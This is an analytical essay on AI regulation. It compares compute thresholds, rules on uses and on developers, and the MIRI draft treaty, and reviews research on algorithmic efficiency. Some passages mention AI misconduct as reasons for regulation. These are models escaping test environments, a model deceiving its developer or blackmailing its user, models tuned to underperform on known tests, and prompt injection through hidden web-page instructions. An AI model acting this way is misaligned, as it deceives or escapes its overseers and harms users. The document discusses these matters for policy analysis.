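Heim and Koessler think a lawmaker has to settle five things together: the risks to counter, the models that could pose them, a metric that picks out those models, the value at which the rule applies, and what the developer must then do. Metrics closely tied to the risk are hard to measure, and the ones that are easy to measure are only loosely related to it. They therefore propose that a crude metric trigger only light, provisional duties, and that burdensome, final duties require a better metric.

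Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under this scheme, it notifies the regulator, protects the model's weights from theft as a precaution, and tests whether the model can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company can relax the precautions if the tests find little, but must add safeguards or delay release if they find a dangerous ability.

Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before beginning a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. A platform that large may be harmless, but its size makes it worth checking.

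Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues against skipping the first stage, the compute threshold. Governor Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with such a threshold, and had asked whether the law should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of how much computation went into it. Transformer replies that somebody still has to decide which systems to evaluate. Without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands of models that nobody expects to be dangerous. Many start-ups, unlike OpenAI or Google, could not afford them.

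Transformer focuses mainly on abilities that no model has yet but the next generation might. These should appear first in the models that use the most compute, so a regulator can set the threshold just above the current generation, test the next one, and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing alarming. This is sensible advice for spotting a dangerous ability when it first appears. Transformer deliberately does not address what to do later, when better methods bring the same ability to smaller models.

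Heim and Koessler also give the filter a limited role, because they think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would apply copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models of every size, deal with discrimination in hiring or education mainly where people use AI for those purposes, and leave tort and criminal law as they are.

### Why compute suits the first stage

Heim and Koessler were choosing among ways to identify risky models, not between regulating models and regulating papers. But a research paper lacks most of the properties they value in compute.

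Compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data such as the next word of a text, falls predictably as training compute grows. These relationships are called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. These links are imperfect, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that compute may become a worse guide as developers spend more of it on teaching models to reason. Still, a reviewer may find even less evidence of risk in a research paper. The paper that introduced the transformer offered little more than a table of translation scores.

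In their ranking of possible metrics, Heim and Koessler rate "model architecture and training algorithm", which is what a typical machine learning paper describes, low for both correlation with risk and ease of measurement. They rate training compute medium for correlation with risk and high for ease of measurement. The ranking is only a first attempt, and it considers how much a design reveals about one model when everything else stays the same. A paper can improve every model that anyone builds afterwards, so its total effect may be much larger than the ranking suggests. That effect is also spread across thousands of projects, so it is hard to write a rule about it.

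A developer can also count compute. Two engineers with the same records should arrive at roughly the same number, whereas two reviewers can easily disagree about whether a paper is dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the industry has no standard method of counting, but a company well above or below the threshold can still tell where it stands. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise finds imperfect proxies easier to administer and more predictable for companies, though it gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. Compute is also fairly hard to fake. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a known test without making it less capable, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. A researcher, by contrast, can disguise a risky paper by describing the work in blander terms.

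Nobody can recall a paper once people have copied it, so officials would have to judge it before publication by forecasting what everyone else might do with it. The developer of a large model reserves thousands of chips in advance, which gives it a financial reason to estimate the compute accurately before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to pre-training. At that point officials need a forecast about only one company's project.

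Outsiders can, in principle, check a model's training compute, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. An Nvidia A100, a common training chip, can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a customer who rents 10,000 of them for ten weeks cannot exceed 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The cloud company can tell from the bill alone, without seeing the customer's data or model design, that this customer might cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk but cannot have reached California's 10^26. Someone checking a paper, however, has to read it, which means disclosing the material that the rule is supposed to contain.

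This may be possible, but it is not yet common practice. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, US and UK all rely on developers' self-reported figures, and none has an independent technical way to verify them. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems plausible for a well-known company with a lot to lose, but less so for a foreign or secretive one.

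Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and experiments. Few universities could pay for either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Limits on papers, by contrast, would fall heavily on universities and students, who write many papers but train few large models.

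This protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million run would cost $7 million after about seven years, and many more organisations would come under the rule. SB 1047 dealt with this by applying its threshold only to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million.

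### Papers and models on the four tests

The table compares a legal restriction on general machine learning papers with a compute threshold followed by capability tests.

| Test | Restricting papers | Compute threshold, then capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| It catches most of what is dangerous | Poor. A rule about dangerous subjects misses general methods such as the transformer | Good if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models; poor for small, specialised models |
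| It spares most harmless work | Poor. A rule broad enough to cover general methods blocks much of the field | Good. Few developers cross the threshold, and most papers and models stay outside the rule |
| Officials can apply it before harm occurs | Poor. They have to predict what other people will do with an idea | Good. They can act on an estimate before training and on test results before release |
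| It stays valid as technology changes | Poor. New methods make a list of sensitive methods obsolete | Uncertain. The number goes out of date, but officials can change it |

A numerical threshold is easier to revise than a list of forbidden ideas, but someone has to revise it. Pistillo and colleagues want lawmakers to require periodic reviews and let regulators update thresholds quickly. They cite a study that found US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires changes "when necessary" but sets no interval.

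### Conduct and speech

American constitutional law is another reason to regulate models rather than papers. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop someone from publishing, as opposed to penalties afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down newspapers, though it allowed for exceptions such as the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

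*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best-known case about technical information. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could help bring about nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing similar information. The government dropped the case, the magazine published the article, and no higher court ruled on the injunction.

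The government had about as strong a case as it could hope for, with a specific weapon, a catastrophic harm and a statute that already covered the subject, but its injunction lasted about six months. "Attention Is All You Need" presented a translation method, so a government trying to block it would have had no identifiable harm to cite and no such statute to rely on.

A duty to notify, test or secure a model regulates conduct, much like the rules for building aircraft or selling medicines. Courts usually accept such rules more readily than restrictions on speech, even if the rules incidentally burden speech. But a US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and a ban on releasing a model's weights could count as a restraint on publication. A law that makes developers publish safety frameworks, as California's does, also raises the question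 of compelled speech. The argument is therefore strongest for rules that require private reports, testing or security.

The First Amendment binds only the government, so a journal or a company can still decline to publish a paper, an option Partnership on AI encouraged researchers to consider. It also does not apply in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights scrutinises prior restraints closely but does not forbid them in principle.

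### When the filter's mistakes are cheap

How well a threshold works depends on the requirements it triggers. Executive Order 14110 required developers above its threshold to report the results of safety tests, but it did not require them to run any. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to push companies into testing anyway, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. Even so, the order did not ensure that the models it identified were examined well.

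Supporters reply that a filter doesn't have to be very accurate if its mistakes impose little burden. When a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer sends a notification, runs some tests and carries on, and the regulator learns who is building what. This reply applies only to harmless models that the rule includes by mistake. Nobody has to test dangerous models below the threshold, and they could do great harm.

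Cheap duties do help indirectly with those missed models, because they let a regulator set the threshold lower. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

Cost of a threshold = F × d + M × h

F is the number of harmless models above the threshold, d is the cost of the duty for each, M is the number of dangerous models below the threshold, and h is the harm from each that the duty would have prevented. As an invented example, suppose that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP brings in 25 more harmless models and two more dangerous ones. If the duty costs $1 million per model, the change costs $25 million and pays for itself if the duty prevents more than $12.5 million of harm per dangerous model. If the duty is a licence that causes delays costing $100 million per model, it would have to prevent more than $1.25 billion of harm per dangerous model.

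The case for thresholds therefore weakens as the duties grow heavier. Heim and Koessler accept that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, which means that more of the dangerous models will fall below it. They still allow some heavier duties, such as precautions that a developer can drop after good test results, or rules that affect only a handful of rich companies.

The EU already requires more than notification and testing, since providers must also reduce risks and secure their models. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that this might seem to go beyond the proper role of a compute threshold, but they hoped the code of practice would vary the required safeguards according to test results. If it does, the EU's scheme stays close to theirs, although the provider of a harmless model still has to pay for evaluation and security until the Commission accepts its arguments.

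Other proposals go much further. Pistillo and colleagues describe a 2024 draft bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require developers of high-compute models to get a permit before training or deployment. They also cite a scheme by Moës and Ryan that classed models above 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, as potentially prohibited.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes basing one of these heavier duties, a pause in development, on a compute threshold, because capability tests can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for. Tests would help officials adjust the threshold over time but would not be the main trigger. This reverses Heim and Koessler's principle, since the crudest evidence would trigger the most drastic duty. If tests are that unreliable, there may be no better evidence to use, but a developer whose harmless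 model crosses the threshold would lose the chance to build it.

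## The case for regulating developers or uses instead of models

Some critics of model thresholds think models are the wrong thing to regulate. In their view, a general-purpose model is much like a general-purpose method, because whether it does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and with what protections. If so, a government that switches from sorting papers into dangerous and harmless ones to sorting models still has the same problem of deciding what to restrict, only at a later stage. Some of these critics would instead regulate particular uses of AI, while others would regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models.

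### Why harm depends on context

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the harm comes from the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never processes. A developer could prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails, including those that marketing departments need.

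Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biology and disinformation. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary synthetic biology, so developers could be certain that a model wouldn't help him only if it refused all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can use a perfectly truthful model by asking for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context himself. They cite research on social media finding that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

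They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already work against phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. In their view, red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, is still useful, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 has a similar purpose.

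Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Later events favour his more modest position. The Cato Institute points to recent incidents in which models used inside AI companies escaped their testing environments. These incidents did not depend on a malicious outside user. The weakness of the test environment mattered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but so did the model's capabilities and tendencies.

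### Compute as evidence of risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that training compute is a good guide to capability, or that capability is a good guide to risk. At the time, she led a research group at Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere presented a shorter version of her argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company had an interest in how models are regulated, though much of the evidence is public.

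Hooker points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters, and Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B. She credits better data, better training methods and distillation. Her comparisons show that size is a poor guide to capability, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests.

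Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, but a lawmaker needs to know at what scale a model can do something dangerous. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically, and researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models. Hooker found no justification in either the EU or the US rules for setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than some other number.

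She notes that a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. This objection is weaker against a rule like the EU's, which deliberately ignores safeguards when deciding whom to cover. Her stronger argument is that risk depends on the whole system. Companies often chain several models together or give a model search tools and other software, and the combination can do things that none of its parts could do alone.

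The lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological data shows how these problems combine. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than earlier models, according to Hooker. Galactica-120B could work with biological sequences but probably fell outside the rule because most of its training data was not biological. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

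Hooker nevertheless wants to keep regulating models. She proposes an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry governments, with extra scrutiny for roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. The cut-off would move automatically, like the EU's threshold for risk of poverty, which is set at 60 percent of median income. But if developers released 400 models one year and 4,000 the next, a 5 percent rule would cover 20 and then 200, even if the number of dangerous models had not changed. A developer also could not be sure where its model ranked until other companies had released theirs, which makes it hard to impose duties before training.

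Heim and Koessler share some of Hooker's caution, calling compute thresholds one tool among many and insufficient by themselves. They still disagree with her about whether a fixed threshold is good enough even to decide which models to test. If small models are catching up as quickly as Hooker believes, a fixed threshold will miss some of the models that most need testing.

### How far the comparison with papers holds

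Part of the case against restricting research papers also applies to regulating models, though neither Hooker nor Narayanan and Kapoor make the comparison. A model that drafts emails is the same whether or not people use it for harm, and so is the transformer design. Rules for papers and rules for models also both go out of date.

Harms are easier to foresee from a trained model than from a research paper. Testers can give a finished model hacking tools and a practice network and watch whether it breaks in. The test won't reveal every harmful use or who will want to misuse the model, but it gives direct evidence of an ability, which a paper on methods rarely does.

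A model threshold also spares far more harmless work than restrictions on papers would, though this advantage may shrink as more models cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. That many models could strain a regulator, but there are far more machine learning papers.

Published model weights are as hard to recall as a published paper, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build a model that refuses to help them, partly because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together. They add that developers have published little evidence of how well such detection works.

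### Rules for uses

A use-based rule imposes duties based on what people do with AI, such as deciding insurance claims or screening job applicants, regardless of which model they use. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, comes close to supporting this approach. He thinks regulating AI applications within a country is broadly feasible and already under way, but that traditional regulation works poorly for the global development of increasingly capable systems, partly because compliance is hard to verify.

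The best argument for use-based rules is that they apply to those who know the context. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans knows what it is deciding and whom the decision affects, while the company that built the model may know neither. The bank can harm applicants as easily with a small model as with a large one, but a compute threshold would exempt the small one. Use-based rules also place no duties on a researcher who trains a model and never uses it for a regulated purpose. Much of the law is already in place, since fraud, for example, is illegal with or without AI.

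Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reply in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that use-based rules can burden AI development at least as much as rules for models do, because they cover far more people. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs.

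The problem was the bill's definition of a decision, which included small choices made on the way to a final one. An employer who advertised a job on social media would be relying on an algorithm to choose who saw it, so might have to write an impact assessment. So might an employer who asked a language model to help draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such duties would discourage companies from adopting AI, or make them leave every decision about it to senior managers. The benefits of a general-purpose technology come largely from many people trying it in different ways, so developers would suffer too as their customers held back.

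HB 1709 is easy to criticize, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business placing the advertisement, though by their own description the bill exempted small corporate users. They also accept that impact assessments could be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide a loan or a claim. A bill limited to final decisions would avoid most of their examples. Still, the examples show that use-based rules also have a scoping problem, because somebody has to define the use.

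Their other objection applies even to well-written rules about use. Some dangers arise before anyone uses a model, such as when it learns during training to deceive its developer. Users can seldom detect such a tendency and may be its victims. Regulating use makes little sense when a model blackmails its own user, and it offers no protection when a model breaks out of a test environment before release. Another prohibition would also do little to deter someone planning a biological attack, which is already a serious crime.

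### Rules for developers

An entity-based threshold depends on facts about the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use one to regulate the large-scale risks of frontier AI, leaving narrow systems such as face recognition to other laws. They estimate that five to ten US firms develop frontier AI. Their sample law covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

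Covered research and development must aim to develop or train advanced AI models on large and varied data. It must also have the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and solve problems in many fields, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical person's. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this wording only as an illustration. Legislators could change the spending amount, count only spending on compute, or require a company to meet several conditions together.

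They prefer this trigger partly because a company's safety depends on more than its models. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important unpublished method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a company might have a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weak model that has that knowledge. Testing each model by itself could miss what someone might do with both.

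Protecting methods from theft raises the same difficulty as restricting papers. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law could describe in advance which algorithms need protection, and they warn that the description might itself reveal valuable secrets. A rule for companies could instead require a developer to secure its own important methods without listing them. This would protect secrets that a company wants to keep, but it wouldn't restrict methods that the company or a university chooses to publish.

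Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to specify which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies found in any of their systems, and report major decisions in between. They also argue that capability thresholds give a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under the law. A company already covered because of its spending gains less by avoiding the tests.

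### Whether spending ages better than compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect an entity-based trigger to need fewer changes, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. Legislators without technical backgrounds can also follow company spending more easily than training methods. For example, OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved at mathematics and coding partly by using more inference compute, the operations a trained model performs when it answers. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI's budget was large enough that a spending rule would have covered the company whichever technique it used.

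Regulators could also try to count inference compute, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that such a threshold would depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself. The rule would then start to resemble use-based regulation.

Ball described a related dilemma in an earlier post, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. If officials raise a compute threshold to spare small companies as computation gets cheaper, they miss small models that have become as capable as older, larger ones. He thought the threshold in Executive Order 14110 was a plausible first draft because its basic purpose was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talking to the government, which would mean the order used compute mainly to identify those four companies.

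A threshold in dollars can also become outdated. A company that spends $400 million a year on AI research and raises its budget by 30 percent annually will pass $1 billion after four years, even if it is no closer to the frontier. Cheaper methods could also let a company build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) attributes the concentration of frontier AI to a period in which better models required ever more scarce chips and energy. If that period ends, both spending and compute thresholds will become less effective. Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim about ageing is plausible for the next few years, but they support it with a general judgement about companies, not data on spending.

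### The comparison with banks and medicines

US law often regulates banks and insurers as companies, with requirements that depend partly on size, but it regulates medicines one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the difference comes from the nature of the risk. Developing a drug takes years, and once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions usually don't make it more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

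Supporters of regulating developers compare frontier AI to banking. A company may provide one system to hundreds of millions of people while attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading it will reveal private information. Passing a test at release won't protect users if the company later stops looking for such attacks.

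The analogy works best for models that a company runs itself. Open-weight models are more like medicines, because the developer has much less control over copies that other people run. A bank's size is also a more direct measure of potential harm than an AI developer's research spending. US law treats a bank with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important, and those assets partly measure how much damage its failure could do. Research spending is an input, like training compute, and a company can spend a great deal on models that perform poorly.

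Another model from financial regulation is an industry body that oversees its own members. The Cato Institute gives the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US securities firms. Lawfare describes a similar body for AI that the executive branch is actively considering. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and a government agency would supervise it, partly to prevent the industry from controlling its own regulator. The law would still need to define "frontier developer" to establish who had to join.

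### Matching the threshold to its purpose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares four kinds of threshold and gives examples from other fields where lawmakers use them.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace safety rules exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping some injury records |
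| The cost of development | Training compute | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users |

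The report recommends starting from the purpose of the law. Legislators who want to protect start-ups can use revenue or number of employees, while those worried about misuse should look at what a model can do. They then have to ask when the figure becomes available, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. For example, a developer learns how many users a model has only after release, which is too late for a law to require careful handling of the training data.

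The California report advises against general developer thresholds, although they seem attractive on these criteria because a company knows its budget before training begins. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees. A threshold based on total size could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

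Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counts only spending on general-purpose AI, so it would exempt a supermarket chain with $100 billion in revenue and a small AI team. The revenue conditions in California and New York also avoid covering such companies, because they apply only to developers that have also passed a compute threshold.

### The spending trigger on the four tests

An entity-based rule is weakest at catching dangerous models. A company could spend $60 million a year and use distillation to copy much of a leading model's ability, including its skill at cyberattacks. It would have no duties under a $1 billion threshold, even if its own tests gave alarming results. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty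 and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

The opposite mistake, regulating a company unnecessarily, is less serious. A company that spends $1.2 billion on general-purpose models and produces only mediocre ones would still have to file reports, but it could easily afford to. The cost would matter more if the law required a licence or constant inspection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as possibilities without endorsing them. Universities and most start-ups would stay well below the threshold, so nearly all harmless work would be exempt. The rule can also apply before a company trains its first large model.

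A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking law, for example, can treat companies under common control as one. Such an arrangement would also be hard to hide for AI developers that are few and well known.

Deciding which spending counts would probably cause more trouble. A carmaker might spend $3 billion on software that drives cars, which is advanced AI but not meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. If the company then trained a language model to talk to drivers and plan their trips, officials would have to decide how much of the budget counted as covered research. They couldn't decide this from the accounts alone, because the proposed definition depends on whether a model is meant to reason at least about as well as a typical person, which is harder to establish than whether its training took 10^26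 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a hybrid that would reduce this difficulty. A law could cover any developer that has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, then regulate the company's security, staff and internal use of AI as well as that model. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it would bring back some disputes about counting compute. It would also cover a company with modest total spending that had done one very large training run, but not the company that spent $60 million on distillation.

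## The case for restricting some research as well

Published research keeps reducing the compute and money needed to train a capable model, which weakens thresholds based on either. Suppose a model skilled at cyberattacks takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A university then publishes a method that trains an equally skilled model with a quarter of the compute, 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who reads the paper can now train such a model without the EU presuming that it poses systemic risk. Some researchers conclude that governments need to limit research as well as models.

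Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn this conclusion into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

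### Compute caps and research bans in the MIRI draft

The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, but smaller runs do not. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main cap, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and set them low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

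Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI, in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A developer running them at a realistic speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs. It also includes ways to train models outside monitored facilities, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Some less worrying research could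 continue under monitoring. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division inside the treaty's technical body would decide which work belongs in which category. In an emergency, the body's director-general could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. At first the council would have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

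Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They still propose restrictions because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute, and a cap on compute doesn't prevent people from finding better algorithms. They rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 after a little over four years, and someone with an unmonitored cluster could train it in a week. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but eventually they would have to monitor consumer computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues would consider wrong even if it were possible.

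They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By the estimate they use, the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of progress. Another such invention might come with little warning, and a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

Other supporters of a pause would not ban research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* instead proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the compute cap as training becomes more efficient. This seems workable as long as the cap stays well above the compute that ordinary people own, which depends on how much new methods help people with little compute.

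### Where efficiency gains come from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derives the threefold figure from a large set of past models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. From 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues' rate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain. Their method treats this gain as a function of time, as if each year's new ideas helped small and large training runs equally.

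Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They undid the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

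A gain of 7.9 falls far short of 22,000. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts that advantage at 6.3-fold with 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold with 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Call the old method A and the new one B. The gain f(C) is defined so that B, trained with compute C / f(C), performs as well as A trained with C. In both cases the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, aC^(−α) for A and bC^(−β) for B. Setting the two losses equal gives

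f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are the same, the power of C is zero, so the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with C. Gundlach and colleagues found a larger exponent for transformers than for LSTMs, but almost no difference in exponent between early and modern transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change that matters more at scale. In 2020 researchers advised developers to spend most additional compute on making models bigger, but in 2022 others showed that training data should grow just as fast. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the 2023 level, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold from the better balance of size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold.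 The first two account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide up gains that multiply. At 10^16 FLOP the total might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI finds the evidence for scale dependence fairly persuasive but points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimates extrapolate across more than five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues', and they didn't test changes in training data.

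Better data may explain much of the remainder. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining public training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes only 3.7-fold. They caution that their models were tiny and that some recipes may help only in large models, where careful data filtering may also matter less. Their result for recipes fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes since the first transformers have helped small training runs little.

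*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which compares different developers' models, attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute and finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the biggest developers gain most from new algorithms. Both findings may be right if small models have benefited mainly from better data and distillation, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments left out, but nobody has shown this yet.

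### How much a compute cap can do by itself

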